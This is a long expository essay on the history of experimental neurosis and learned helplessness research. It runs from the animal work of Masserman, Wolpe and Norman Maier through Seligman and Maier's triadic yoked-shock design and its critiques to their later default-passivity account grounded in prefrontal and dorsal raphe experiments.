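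One of the two lambs was without its mother during the shocks, but it had also been without her since birth, which harms a lamb even if it gets no shocks. Separating the two effects would require a motherless lamb that got no shocks and a mother-reared lamb that was alone only for the test. The psychiatrist John Bowlby, who was developing his theory of maternal deprivation, turned to Liddell's work for experimental support. The deaths fit his concern well enough, but they are weaker evidence about conditioning.

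### Gantt's dogs

Gantt stayed closest to Pavlov. He repeated the breakdown with metronome rates, and he also had an accident like the Leningrad flood, when his dogs escaped one night and a watchman clubbed them back into their kennels. Some then did badly in their conditioning experiments, while others, including a dog called Billy, seemed unaffected. Most of his book on the subject follows one dog, Nick, over nine years from February 1932. Gantt thought the great advantage of animals was that an experimenter could create a breakdown and trace its whole course, while a doctor usually meets a patient whose neurosis is already complete. Boakes found it hard to say what one should conclude from all the detail about Nick. Studying one dog for nine years can show that a disturbance lasts and changes, but each experiment could also have affected Nick, and we can't know how he would have fared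 without them.

### Masserman's cats

Masserman also blamed conflict, but he meant conflict between motives, such as hunger and fear. He had trained as a psychoanalyst and was highly critical of Pavlov's theory of the brain. He thought the soldiers he treated during the Second World War had broken down because they were torn between escaping and doing their duty, and he hoped to show the same process in cats.

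Cats had already broken down in a similar experiment in the late 1930s. The researchers tried to train six cats to open a food box within ten seconds of a light and a bell, and shocked them when they were late. The five that failed to learn behaved strangely for at least two months. Masserman's cats, by contrast, learned their task before he disrupted their feeding. *Neurosis and Alcohol*, a 1944 report, describes how sixteen cats learned to open a box of food, then to feed only after a signal, and finally to work a switch that produced the signal, so they could decide when to eat. Scientific American's *Small Jets of Air Make Cats Neurotic* (1950) describes how a harmless jet of air then struck the cat's nose as it lifted the lid. Other cats got a shock as they crossed a grid to the box.

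The cats hesitated at the switch. Some lost interest in mice, and one tried to shrink into the wall of the cage. The sixteen cats in the alcohol experiment developed phobias, physical signs of anxiety and a loss of dominance. The air jet shows that the cause need not be very painful. But all these cats got their air jet or shock at the food box. To show that the conflict mattered, Masserman would have needed to give other cats the same air jets somewhere else, when they were not trying to eat.

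He tried several treatments. Sometimes he petted a cat and gave it a lot of attention, which he compared to the relationship between patient and analyst. He also turned off the current and forced cats to cross the grid to the food. In the alcohol experiment, cats given a drink before the conflict lost their trained skills in order, starting with the most complicated, until only simple feeding was left. A drink given after the conflict also partly broke up the neurotic behaviour. One would expect this if the neurosis were a complicated piece of learning and alcohol interferes with complicated learning, whether the cat had learned a conflict or a fear.

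Electroshock to the brain had a similar effect but did more harm. *Effects of Cerebral Electroshock on Experimental Neuroses in Cats* reports that six neurotic cats lost their phobias and compulsions and went back to simpler, more normal behaviour. But all six also became worse at complex tasks, as did two normal cats that got the same treatment, and only two of the eight recovered. The decline in the normal cats makes it likely that the shocks removed the neurosis by impairing the cats more broadly.

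Boakes calls Masserman's experiments poor science even by the standards of the 1940s. Masserman's criteria were loose, his reports left out basic details of method and results, and the people judging a cat knew what had been done to it. He relied partly on film, and *Cats on the Couch* (Winter, 2016) argues that his films helped viewers see emotion and purpose in the animals. A film lets other people look at the same cat, but they would also need to see untreated cats, without being told which was which.

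### Wolpe's control

Wolpe adapted Masserman's method and added the comparison group it lacked. He trained six cats to approach a food cup when a buzzer sounded, then shocked each one as it was about to seize the meat. Six other cats, never trained to feed at the signal, heard a hooter and were shocked in the cage. If conflict between hunger and fear caused the neurosis, these cats should have been much less disturbed than the first six.

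Wolpe's cats developed many of the same symptoms as Masserman's. During the shocks they howled, tensed their muscles and breathed fast, and their pupils widened. They did the same when he put them back in the cage, even many months later, though he never shocked them again. Wolpe concluded that an experimental neurosis is an intense anxiety response that the animal has learned to make to whatever was around it during the shock. On this view, Masserman's cats were neurotic because he had frightened them, and the food was not a cause.

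Wolpe reasoned that if anxiety stops a cat from eating, then eating might stop the anxiety, provided the anxiety was weak enough to begin with. He therefore fed the cats in a series of rooms, starting with the one least like the experimental room. A cat that had become calm in the cage still feared the sound that had accompanied the shock, and Wolpe had to remove that fear separately, by a similar series of small steps. Athabasca University's *Joseph Wolpe (1915–1997)* quotes his later statement that the method had worked in a dozen animals and failed in none.

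The treatment is weaker evidence about the cause than the control group. Masserman had also seen cats recover when they ate in the box, and according to the textbook chapter *Desensitization and Exposure Therapies*, he concluded that they had broken through the conflict. Both men could explain the recovery. A cat that eats in a series of rooms also spends time in those rooms without a shock, so some of the improvement may have been ordinary extinction. Still, Wolpe's explanation is simpler, because it relies only on Pavlovian conditioning.

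### What a defender of conflict could say

Counting blocked escape as conflict would put the second group of cats in conflict too, since a cat that gets a shock in a small cage wants to escape and can't. But every animal that gets a shock it can't avoid would then be in conflict, and the theory would predict nothing that a theory of fear doesn't. The theory would also be close to the later interpretation of these experiments as cases of lost control. Hungry cats in the cage were later torn between eating and fear, but by then the shocks had already caused the breakdowns.

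Wolpe showed only that conflict over food is unnecessary for a neurosis. Conflict might still make one worse or longer. The finding that both groups had "many of the same symptoms" is imprecise and comes from six cats in each group, so the severity could still have differed. Testing this would require two groups with the same feeding training and the same number of shocks, one shocked at the food cup and the other at random moments in the cage, and observers who did not know which group each cat was in. I suspect the cats shocked at the food cup would be more reluctant to eat and about as anxious otherwise, but Wolpe's experiment can't settle it.

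Wolpe's theory can't easily explain the breakdowns of animals that were never shocked. The dog trained with the circle and the ellipse got only food or no food, and so did Petrova's excitable dog, which broke down during the three-minute waits. Fear conditioning needs something to be afraid of. Pavlov's dogs missed expected meals and stood in harnesses every week without harm, so the unpleasantness of either doesn't easily explain the breakdowns. Wolpe's definition of neurosis also favored his theory, because it required anxiety and so excluded a dog that quietly lost its responses to food.

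The word "neurosis" most likely covered at least two things. Wolpe's account fits the cats, and probably much of what happened to Erofeeva's dogs and the dogs in the flood. It does not explain breakdowns over hard problems that involved no pain. Conflict may have caused those, but neither Pavlov nor his followers ran the controls needed to show it.

### Norman Maier's rats

The psychologist Norman Maier (not the Steven Maier of the helplessness experiments) gave rats a problem that had no solution. Gladin (1953) describes the procedure in *An Experimental Analysis of Abnormal Fixation in the Rat*. The rat stands on a small platform and jumps about eight inches to one of two windows, each covered by a card. One card is black with a white circle and the other is white with a black circle. At first the rat can knock down either card and find food behind it. Then the experimenter starts locking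 the windows at random, so that whichever card or side the rat chooses, it hits a locked window on half its jumps and falls into a net.

After a few trials most rats refuse to jump. The experimenter then forces them to, with an electric shock, taps on the tail or a blast of air from behind. Some of Maier's rats had violent seizures, which he treated as a nervous breakdown caused by the impossible choice. On New Year's Day 1939 newspapers reported that his work on neurosis in rats had won a $1,000 science prize. Critics, chiefly the psychologist Clifford Morgan, attributed the seizures to the noise of the air blast. If they were right, the sound alone would cause seizures in a rat that had no problem to solve, and the seizures would not be evidence about conflict. Dewsbury (1993) wrote a history of the dispute and connects it with the question of who had access to the scientific journals.

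The noise can't explain the fixed responses these rats also developed. After briefly trying both windows, a rat would settle on one response, usually jumping to the same side every time. Maier kept the problem insoluble for 80 to 240 trials, at ten a day, and then made it soluble. One card now always led to food, the other was always locked, and the cards changed sides at random. Across three of his studies, 10 of 34 rats learned to choose the card that led to food, while the other 24 were still jumping to the same side after 200 trials. Maier called this an abnormal fixation and argued that frustration, past a certain threshold, produces behaviour that has no goal.

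The fixated rats seemed to have noticed the difference between the cards. They hesitated longer before the locked card than before the open one, and often jumped at it half-heartedly, which softened the impact, but they did not jump to the other side. Maier wrote that the rat persists "even when it knows better". Pavlov similarly believed that his dog could still detect the difference between the shapes but had lost the ability to act on it. Maier had better evidence, because he could time the hesitation.

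A fixated rat still got food on five of its ten daily jumps, as often as during the insoluble problem. The only change was that the cards now predicted where the food was, and a rat that had found them useless for 160 trials had little reason to start using them. Gladin adds that position habits are common in rats anyway. He cites Hebb's example of a rat that learned to jump to a nearby platform. When the experimenter moved the platform, the rat hesitated and then jumped into the empty space where it had been.

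Several psychologists explained the fixations as ordinary habits. Waite (1956), in *The reinforcement variable in response fixation*, reviews the attempts:

- O. H. Mowrer argued that a rat on the stand is afraid, and that any jump gets it off the stand and so brings relief.
- Wolpe thought that the reward was escape from the shock or the air blast.
- H. C. Wilcoxon pointed to partial reinforcement, the well-established finding that a response rewarded only some of the time is harder to extinguish. He rewarded one group of rats every time they jumped to one side, and 38% later fixated. When he rewarded jumps to that side half the time, 92% did. Maier's own insoluble problem gave 58%.

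The evidence went against Wolpe's proposal. Fixations were no stronger in rats that had needed more shocks or air blasts to make them jump. Maier's colleague Klee also produced fixations with food as the only incentive, and 75% of his rats failed the soluble problem after the insoluble one. By contrast, 83% of the rats he had allowed to find food on every jump to a preferred side learned it. Mowrer's proposal survives these results, since the fall into the net might be frightening enough on its own. But it doesn't explain why the rats divided so sharply into those that learned in about 80 trials and those that never did. Wilcoxon's results are the best evidence that fixations were habits, although Waite objected that Wilcoxon's procedure departed from Maier's and that the rats in the 92% group may have been frustrated too.

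Feldman, one of Maier's collaborators, ran the experiment that bears most directly on conflict. He guided rats by hand to the same side on each of 160 trials and rewarded them half the time, so they made the same response, as often and with the same reward, as a rat that fixates on its own. None of them fixated when they were given the soluble problem. Being rewarded half the time is evidently not enough by itself to cause fixation. The guided rats never had to choose between two windows that might both be locked, and a defender of conflict could fairly point to that. But a rat may learn less from a jump that somebody else makes for it, in which case the guided rats had no strong habit to persist.

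Experimental psychologists abandoned the question before it was answered. Koch (2019) describes how they came to doubt that clashing forces produce neurosis, and eventually rejected neurosis as a disease altogether. One practical reason was that nobody could produce stable neurotic symptoms in rats. Maier's fixations were stable, but each was a single response on one piece of apparatus. Nineteen of the twenty rats that Gladin observed ate reliably, some so eagerly that he had to pull them away from the food, and after falling into the net they tended to walk towards him.

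## How did Seligman and Maier isolate lack of control?

Seligman and Maier gave two groups of dogs the same average amount of shock but let only one group switch it off. A day later, the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks escaped shock as well as dogs that had never been shocked, while most of the dogs without control rarely escaped. None of the experiments on neurosis had included this comparison. Wolpe used two groups of cats, but neither could control the shock.

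### A nuisance in Solomon's laboratory

In the mid-1960s the psychologist Richard Solomon and his students at the University of Pennsylvania were testing a theory of avoidance. When an animal jumps a barrier at a warning light and so gets no shock, nothing obvious rewards the jump. Solomon's group proposed that the animal comes to fear the warning and that relief from this fear is the reward. If so, any frightening signal should make a trained dog jump, even one the dog had met only outside the shuttle box. To test this, the experimenters had to pair a signal with shock in the hammock, teach the dog to avoid shock in the shuttle box, and then present the hammock signal there. According to Maier and colleagues, Leaf and Overmier were at the second step when they met the dogs that would not learn to jump. Seligman, a student in the same laboratory, and Maier, who worked next door, wanted to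 know how the hammock sessions had affected the dogs.

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, showed that the effect did not depend on a signal. They gave three groups of eight dogs unsignalled shocks on different schedules, then tested each dog on ten trials in the shuttle box the next day. Dogs that had received 64 five-second shocks failed on 68 of their 80 trials. Dogs failed on 55 trials after 640 half-second shocks and 42 after 64 half-second shocks, compared with 16 for untreated dogs.

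They also tested two existing explanations. The dogs might have grown used to shock and stopped minding it, but increasing the current in the shuttle box by almost half did not make them move. Or they might have learned some movement in the hammock, such as tensing a leg, that made the shock hurt less and later interfered with jumping. To rule this out, Overmier and Seligman paralysed eight dogs with the drug curare, kept them breathing with a machine, and gave them the shocks. The dogs could move again within hours, but the next day they failed on 47 of 80 trials, compared with 13 for dogs that had received curare and no shock.

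Overmier and Seligman suggested that the dogs had learned to be helpless, and that the cause might be their lack of control over the shock. Their experiments could not show that lack of control was the cause, because no dog could control the shock in the hammock. They compared the shocked dogs only with dogs that had received no shock there, so the shock alone might have caused the harm. Maier and colleagues credit Overmier and Seligman's paper with comparing escapable and inescapable shock, but that comparison first appeared in Seligman and Maier's experiment.

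### Three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier used 24 dogs, eight to a group. A dog in the escape group lay in the hammock with a panel on either side of its head and received 64 shocks. Each shock lasted 30 seconds unless the dog pressed a panel to stop it. Every dog in this group learned to press the panels and got quicker over the session.

The yoked group also received 64 shocks, but pressing their panels did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average on that trial, so the shocks grew shorter through the session and added up to 226 seconds. These dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The third group did not go into the hammock. The next day all three groups had ten trials in the shuttle box.

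| Group | Mean time to jump (limit 60 s) | Mean failures in ten trials | Dogs failing at least nine trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop the shocks | 27.00 s | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked, no control | 48.22 s | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shock | 25.93 s | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

Experimenters now call this a triadic design. It isolates control because the yoked dogs got the same average amount of shock as the escape group but couldn't stop it. If Seligman and Maier had compared only yoked and untreated dogs, the difference could have come from pain, restraint, exhaustion or lack of control. The escape group also went through the pain and restraint, but behaved almost exactly like the untreated dogs, so the difference between the two shocked groups should come from control.

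Each yoked dog received shocks of the escape group's average length, so the match was looser than later descriptions suggest. A slow dog in the escape group got longer shocks than any yoked dog, and a fast one got shorter shocks. *Learned Helplessness*, a long research review by Maier and Seligman (1976), nonetheless described the two groups' shocks as identical. The escape dogs could also tell when a shock was about to end, because they could stop it themselves, while the yoked dogs could not. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of control from the benefit of being able to predict relief.

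Seligman and Maier also removed two dogs from the escape group because the dogs had failed to stop 18 of their last 20 shocks. Removing slow learners from only one group could make that group look better in the shuttle box. One of the two was too ill to test. The other escaped normally 48 hours later, but this is only weakly reassuring, because Overmier and Seligman had found that even helpless dogs usually recover by then. If both dogs had failed in the shuttle box, the escape group would have had two failures among ten dogs, still far fewer than the yoked group's six out of eight.

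### Is yoking biased?

Russell Church, an experimental psychologist, had argued in the early 1960s that a yoked design can produce a difference between groups even when control has no effect, because individual animals differ. The shocks that an animal with control receives depend on its own characteristics, while the shocks that a yoked animal receives depend on another animal's.

An invented example shows how this could matter for helplessness. Suppose half the dogs are sensitive and press the panel after 2 seconds, and half are tough and press it after 10. Each second of shock does 5 units of harm to a sensitive dog and 1 unit to a tough dog. In the escape group, every dog suffers 10 units. In the yoked group, shocks last 6 seconds on average for both kinds of dog, so sensitive dogs suffer 30 units and tough dogs 6, an average of 18. The yoked group suffers more harm, even though both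 groups got the same amount of shock and control itself had no effect.

Maier and Seligman dismissed Church's objection in a footnote to their 1976 review. They wrote that Church had criticised the use of yoked animals as a control group, whereas in their experiments the yoked animals were the experimental group. This is a poor reply, because the imbalance in the example doesn't depend on what anyone calls the groups. Giving each yoked dog the group's average shock, as in 1967, doesn't remove the imbalance either. The dispute continued into the late 1980s. *Response bias in the yoked control procedure* (Wasserman, 1988) is a commentary on the problem, and Church's publication list at Brown University includes a 1989 chapter on the yoked design.

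The results are a better reply. In the example, the escape group suffers more than half as much harm as the yoked group, so it should do noticeably worse than dogs that were never shocked. But the real escape group did about as well as the unshocked dogs. Differences in sensitivity could explain this only if nearly every vulnerable dog happened to press the panel quickly enough to avoid any lasting harm. Seligman and Maier's immunisation experiment also provided evidence that did not depend on yoking.

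### Immunisation

If dogs learn in the hammock that nothing they do affects the shocks, then learning beforehand that they can stop a shock should protect them. Seligman and Maier tested this with three groups of nine dogs. The first group had ten ordinary escape trials in the shuttle box, 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock the next day, and 30 more shuttle box trials on the third day. The second had the same inescapable shocks without earlier training. The third had the shuttle box training but lay in the hammock for 90 minutes without shock, so that restraint alone could not explain the results.

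The dogs with no earlier training failed far more often than the others throughout their forty trials. The dogs that had first learned to escape did about as well as those that got no shock in the hammock, apart from a small, temporary setback. They also pressed the panels in the hammock more than the untrained dogs did, although pressing did not stop the shocks.

Both groups received the same 64 five-second shocks in the hammock, and no dog's behaviour affected how long they lasted. The protected dogs had also received extra shocks in the shuttle box beforehand, so Church's argument cannot explain why they did better. Seligman and Maier later added nine dogs whose first shocks in the shuttle box were inescapable. These dogs became as helpless as the untrained ones, so earlier shocks in the shuttle box were not enough to protect a dog.

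However, the protected dogs had already practised the response that the test required, so they might have jumped on the third day out of habit, whatever they expected. Maier and Rhoades addressed this problem in an experiment on rats, unpublished when the 1976 review described it, by using different responses in training and testing. Some rats first learned to stop shocks by turning a small wheel with their paws. All the shocked rats then received inescapable shocks in a tube, and the test was running back and forth in a shuttle box. Although turning a wheel is poor practice for running, the rats that had learned to stop shocks with the wheel learned to escape better than the other shocked rats, though not quite as well as rats that had never been shocked.

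### Pulling dogs across the barrier

Seligman and colleagues then treated four of the helpless dogs from the 1967 experiment. They reasoned that a dog that never jumps cannot learn that jumping works, so they would have to get it to jump. They took away the barrier, leaving a divider five inches high, opened a window on the far side and called "Here, boy" during the warning and the shock. One dog began to escape reliably after about 20 trials, but the other three did not move.

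The experimenters then tied two long leashes to each of these dogs, ran one out of each end of the box, and pulled the dog to the safe side on every trial. They needed less force as the trials went on, and after 20, 35 and 50 pulls respectively the dogs began to cross by themselves. When the experimenters gradually raised the barrier back to shoulder height, all four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial, and they still did so five to ten days later.

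The helpless dogs had to be pulled across repeatedly, whereas an untreated dog usually learns after one successful jump. Seligman and colleagues took the slow start as evidence that the dogs had learned something in the hammock that interfered with learning to escape. But they had no comparison group of helpless dogs that were pulled across while the shock stopped at random. Such a group would have shown whether the dogs needed to discover that crossing stopped the shock or only needed to start moving again. Time alone probably doesn't explain the recovery, since the dogs had failed in two sessions a week apart and kept failing until the treatment began.

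### Which dogs became helpless, and for how long

Maier and Seligman counted about 150 dogs that received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969. Roughly 100 of them failed to learn to escape, and the rest behaved like untreated dogs, with almost none in between. About 5% of several hundred untreated dogs also never learned. The dogs were mongrels of unknown history, and Maier and Seligman suspected that these differences depended on their lives before the laboratory. A stray that had looked after itself, for example, might arrive already immunised against helplessness.

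Seligman and Groves's results gave Maier and Seligman some support for this. Dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little chance to control anything, needed only two sessions of inescapable shock to stay helpless for a week, while mongrels from outside got four. But a cage also deprives a dog of things like exercise and company, so cage rearing is only a rough test of the idea.

The effect fades quickly after a single session, which is hard for a theory of learning to explain because dogs do not usually forget an important lesson in two days. In Overmier and Seligman's test, dogs failed 57 of 80 trials after 24 hours but only 18 after 48 hours. Maier and Seligman replied that memories of earlier control could interfere with a single lesson in helplessness, much as old habits return after brief new training. This fits the cage-reared dogs, which had fewer such memories, and the rats, which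 also lived in cages and were still helpless a week after one session. The explanation would be more convincing if they had predicted these results in advance.

### The learned-expectation account

Earlier theories of learning described pairings, such as a press followed by relief or a press followed by nothing. Seligman and Maier argued that an animal can also learn that two things are unrelated. On some trials, a dog in the hammock turns its head and the shock happens to stop. On others, the shock continues after the dog turns its head, or stops while the dog keeps still. Over many trials the dog learns that the shock is equally likely to end whatever it does. From then on it expects its actions to be useless, even when it is shocked in a new place.

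Maier and Seligman described three kinds of deficit that follow from this:

- **Motivational:** the animal makes fewer attempts, because the main incentive to act during a shock is the expectation that acting will help.
- **Cognitive:** the animal has trouble learning that a response worked, even when it did. About a third of the shocked dogs escaped once and then stopped jumping.
- **Emotional:** the animal is more distressed by shocks it cannot control than by those it can. Seligman later proposed that fear gives way to depression once the animal has learned that it has no control.

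The cognitive deficit is the most distinctive part of the theory. A tired or frightened dog might also stop trying, but it should notice when a jump ends the pain.

The best-known experiment on the emotional deficit at first suggested that having control was more harmful than lacking it. In 1958 Joseph Brady and his colleagues gave shocks to four "executive" monkeys, which could avoid them by pressing a bar, and to four yoked monkeys, which could not. Only the executives developed stomach ulcers and died. But Brady had chosen as executives the four monkeys that started pressing soonest, and these may have been the most easily upset. When the psychologist Jay Weiss repeated the design with rats and assigned them at random, the rats with control had fewer and less severe ulcers and lost less weight than their yoked partners.

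Maier and Seligman wondered whether loss of control also caused the experimental neuroses. Pavlov's dogs and Liddell's sheep could not affect what happened to them, and Masserman had found that animals recovered more readily if they could work the switches for their food. In a study by the physiologist Charles Stroebel, rhesus monkeys learned to press a lever that cooled their overheated chamber and controlled noise, light and mild shocks. Stroebel then moved the lever out of reach but left it in sight. The monkeys had no further heat, noise or shocks, but they became weak and unkempt, and two spent hours catching imaginary insects.

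Stroebel's monkeys are the best of these cases, because they lost control and nothing painful followed. But there was no yoked group, and Maier and Seligman acknowledged that nobody had deliberately varied control in the work on neurosis. Lack of control also can't be sufficient for a neurosis, since the many dogs of Pavlov's that stayed healthy had no more control over their food than the ones that became neurotic.

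The triadic experiment also does not show what the animals learned. The default-passivity theory that Maier and Seligman adopted in 2016, after experiments on the brain, also predicts the results seen in all three groups.

### Did the animals learn to keep still?

In the 1970s most critics accepted that uncontrollable shock made animals fail, but attributed this to movement rather than expectations. Bracewell and Black proposed in 1974 that struggling against restraint made the shocks hurt more, so animals learned to hold still. Anisman and Waller proposed that rats come to freeze when they can't do anything about a shock. Both ideas could explain why controllable shock did no harm, since an animal that can end a shock doesn't need to hold still or freeze.

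Maier had already tested something close to this in 1970. He placed panels a quarter of an inch from a dog's head, above it and on both sides, and the shock stopped only if the dog touched none of them for a set time. These dogs learned to control the shock by keeping almost perfectly still. If keeping still were the problem, they should have done very badly in the shuttle box. They were slow to learn there, but all of them eventually did, while half of their yoked partners never learned in twelve days of testing.

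Experiments on rats offered a more precise test. A rat crosses a shuttle box within about three seconds of its first shock, whether or not it has had inescapable shocks before, so a single crossing showed no helplessness. When the rat had to cross and come back before the shock stopped, half of the rats with earlier inescapable shock never learned to do it, and all the others did. A critic could say that the double crossing simply took more effort. Maier and Testa answered this in 1975 with two small changes:

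- They kept the double crossing but interrupted the shock for one second after the rat's first crossing. Rats with earlier inescapable shock now learned as well as the others.
- They required only a single crossing but stopped the shock a second late. Rats with earlier inescapable shock now learned badly, and the delay had no effect on the others.

The rats made the same movement with and without each change. The changes affected how easily the rats could notice that crossing had stopped the shock, and a habit of freezing should not depend on that. This is the strongest evidence from the period that the shocked animals had trouble learning, in addition to any reluctance to move.

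### Depleted noradrenaline

Weiss and his colleagues proposed that helpless animals were too depleted of noradrenaline to jump. Some nerve cells use noradrenaline to signal to others, and the brain needs it for vigorous movement. Weiss had found less of it in the brains of rats after inescapable shock than in rats that received the same shocks but could control them. Depletion would also explain why the dogs recovered in two days, because the brain replaces its noradrenaline.

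His group showed that a purely physical stress could have a similar effect. They made rats swim for three and a half minutes in water at 2°C, which lowers noradrenaline. Half an hour later these rats were slow to learn in the shuttle box, while rats that had swum in warm water were not. The cold swim made no difference when a rat could escape by poking its nose through a hole, which takes little effort. After fourteen sessions of cold swimming or shock, the deficit disappeared, as expected if the brain adapts to repeated stress.

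Maier and Seligman replied that Weiss's experiments concerned a different effect. Weiss took most of his measurements almost immediately after at least twenty hours of strong shock, whereas a helplessness experiment on rats used about an hour of much weaker shock and a test a day later. Jackson and Maier repeated the cold swim and found a large deficit after 30 minutes but none after 24 hours. Half an hour after the swim, the rats lay motionless on a table and had difficulty righting themselves. Fifteen daily sessions of the weaker inescapable shock did not cure helplessness, though Weiss's theory predicted that they would.

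This is a good reply for the rats, though several of its experiments were unpublished and came from Maier's and Seligman's own laboratories. Weiss limited his explanation of helplessness to the dogs, but neither he nor Maier and Seligman had measurements from dogs to test it. Lasting helplessness after several sessions is harder for him to explain, because noradrenaline should have recovered within a week.

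### Learned inactivity and the choice task

In 1976 Howard Glazer and Weiss proposed a different explanation for the longer-lasting failures. A rat thrashes when a shock begins and quietens after a few seconds. If the shock lasts five or six seconds, it usually ends while the rat is quiet, so relief rewards inactivity. The rat then stays inactive in the shuttle box too. Unlike depletion, a learned habit need not fade within two days. Rats that could stop the shock by moving would never acquire this habit.

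Glazer and Weiss's explanation depends on the length of the shocks, because a very short shock ends before the rat has gone quiet. The title of a 1979 paper by Altenor, Volpicelli and Seligman reports poor escape after both short and long inescapable shocks. In 1967, many of Overmier and Seligman's dogs had also failed to escape after half-second shocks. But Glazer and Weiss's explanation could still hold for longer shocks if short ones harm animals for some other reason.

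Jackson, Alexander and Maier tried in 1980 to settle the matter by separating learning from movement. They used a Y-shaped maze in which a rat could end the shock only by turning into the correct arm. A rat can turn the correct way however slowly it moves, so the number of errors measures learning separately from speed. Rats that had received inescapable shock made more errors, which neither inactivity nor a shortage of noradrenaline should cause.

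Maier and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Minor, Jackson and Maier in which rats could escape only by holding back an active response. Rats that had earlier received inescapable shock kept making the response and failed to escape because they moved too much. No theory that relies on reduced movement can explain this.

These results rule out a pure movement deficit, but they do not establish that the rats expected to have no control. Maier and colleagues reported in 2000 that uncontrollable shock seems to shift an animal's attention from its own responses to outside cues. This shift would explain the errors in the maze, where the rat had to notice which way it had turned, even if the rat had no belief about control. Lee and Maier had found in 1988 that rats given uncontrollable shock learned better than normal rats when a task required close attention to outside cues. A rat that believed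 nothing it did mattered should not do better than normal at any task in which its choices count.

Maier and colleagues also acknowledged that animals often moved less after uncontrollable shock, as well as having a learning deficit. The expectation account did not adequately explain many other effects, such as poorer maternal behaviour and a stronger response to morphine.

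## Why did Maier and Seligman reverse their theory?

Maier and Seligman reversed their theory because it could not explain a result from experiments on rats' brains. Rats that had learned to stop a shock still became passive if the experimenters had silenced part of the prefrontal cortex beforehand. The old theory attributed passivity to learning that one has no control, but these rats had control. According to their new theory, the default-passivity account, the shock itself causes passivity, and learning that one has control can prevent it.

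### What the old theory left open

In 1967 only the yoked dogs failed in the shuttle box, so Seligman and Maier asked what those dogs had learned. They did not ask why the dogs with control were unharmed, because nobody expected shock to have lasting effects on behaviour. Baratta and colleagues point out that the medical database PubMed lists 158 papers on "psychological stress" for 1967 and more than 14,000 for 2022. Seligman and Maier thought helplessness was purely learned, and even predicted that food an animal could not control would have a similar effect.

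Repeating the triadic experiment could not rule out another explanation, that shock harms every animal and control prevents the harm. Overmier explored this idea with Minor and Dess in a 1991 chapter, *Inverting the traditional view of 'learned helplessness'*.

### Serotonin and the dorsal raphe nucleus

Maier's laboratory, by then at the University of Colorado, at first looked for a brain system that uncontrollable shock switches on. It found one in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of about 30,000 nerve cells in the rat's brainstem. Roughly a third of these cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger, into many other parts of the brain. Serotonin increases fear in the amygdala and inhibits escape in part of the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. The raphe also sends fibres to the dorsal striatum, which animals need for learning responses such as escape. A large release of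 serotonin could therefore make a rat frightened, slow to flee and slow to learn that fleeing works.

In the Colorado experiments, a rat sits in a small box with a wheel at the front, and electrodes are attached to its tail, which sticks out at the back. One rat can end each shock by turning the wheel with its paws. This also ends the shock for a yoked partner, whose own wheel does nothing. The two rats get exactly the same shocks, whereas the 1967 experiments matched only group averages. A typical session has 100 shocks about a minute apart. As the rat gets faster, the required turn grows from a quarter of the wheel to as many as four full turns, so that the rat has to keep working.

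The serotonin level in the raphe rises steeply and stays high in yoked rats, but rises only briefly at the start in rats with control. The yoked rats' serotonin cells remain oversensitive afterwards, and even five minutes with a young rat makes them release a large amount of serotonin. Destroying the raphe prevents the later passivity and fear, and so does a drug that quiets its serotonin cells, whether the rat gets it during the shocks or at the later test. Activating those cells with a drug, without any shock, produces the same passivity and fear. This last result matters most for the dispute about learning, because a rat that has had no shocks cannot have learned that shocks are uncontrollable.

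The raphe also explains why helplessness fades in two or three days better than Maier and Seligman's earlier proposal, interference from old memories. Its serotonin cells have receptors that reduce the cells' firing when serotonin builds up. Prolonged high levels make these receptors less sensitive for a few days, during which the cells release too much serotonin. But this doesn't explain why Seligman and Groves's dogs still failed a week after several sessions of shock, or why some rats did after a single session, because the receptors recover sooner than that.

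The raphe probably can't detect whether a shock is controllable, because it is small and doesn't receive the information about movement and touch needed to connect a turn of the wheel with the end of a shock. The regions that excite the raphe during shock don't make the distinction either. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical for the Behavioral and Neurochemical Consequences of Uncontrollable Stress in the Male Rat* (2016) reports that input from one of them, the lateral habenula, is necessary for the effects of uncontrollable shock, but that having control does not reduce this input. Shock therefore strongly excites the raphe in all the rats, and something must inhibit it in those with control.

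The likely candidate was the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, because it supplies almost all the raphe's direct input from the cortex. Its fibres excite inhibitory cells in the raphe, which quiet the serotonin cells.

### Silencing the prefrontal cortex

Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005), in *Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior and dorsal raphe nucleus*, tested whether rats need this region to benefit from control. The experiment had four steps:

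1. The experimenters injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, into the ventral (lower) part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Other rats got an injection without the drug.
2. Some rats then received shocks they could end by turning the wheel, some were their yoked partners, and some got no shock.
3. The experimenters measured serotonin in the raphe.
4. Later, after the drug had worn off, they tested the rats' fear and their ability to escape in a shuttle box.

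The rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex learned as quickly as the others to end the shocks by turning the wheel. But their raphe became as active as that of yoked rats, and in the later tests they froze more and escaped as badly as the yoked rats. The drug made no difference to yoked rats or to rats that had no shock.

| Condition | Learned-expectation account predicts | Default-passivity account predicts | Result |
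|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | Escapes | Escapes | Escaped |
| Control over the shock | Escapes | Escapes | Escaped |
| Yoked, no control | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Control, prefrontal region silenced | Escapes | Passive | Passive |

The first three conditions are those of the triadic design, and the two theories make the same predictions for them. They differ on the fourth, in which rats could end the shock by turning a wheel, but the brain region that normally restrains the raphe was silenced. These rats learned to turn the wheel. The old theory predicts that they would not become helpless, because they had no reason to expect their actions to be useless. The new theory predicts that they would, because they received as much shock as the other rats without that region's restraint on the raphe.

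According to the old theory, a passive animal has learned that its actions make no difference. The silenced rats had little evidence for that, because turning the wheel ended the shock time after time. A defender of the theory could reply that they turned the wheel without learning that this mattered, and later experiments suggest that may well be right. But the theory requires the rats to have learned that turning the wheel made no difference.

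The yoked rats are a further problem for this defence. To learn that an outcome is independent of its actions, an animal has to compare the same two probabilities that it compares to detect control. If the prefrontal region makes this comparison, silencing it should have stopped the yoked rats from learning that they were helpless, so they should have escaped better, but they did not. Another part of the brain could still learn about independence, but there is no sign of this in the experiment. The same doubt would apply to any claim that an animal or machine has learned to be helpless, since exposure alone might have made it passive.

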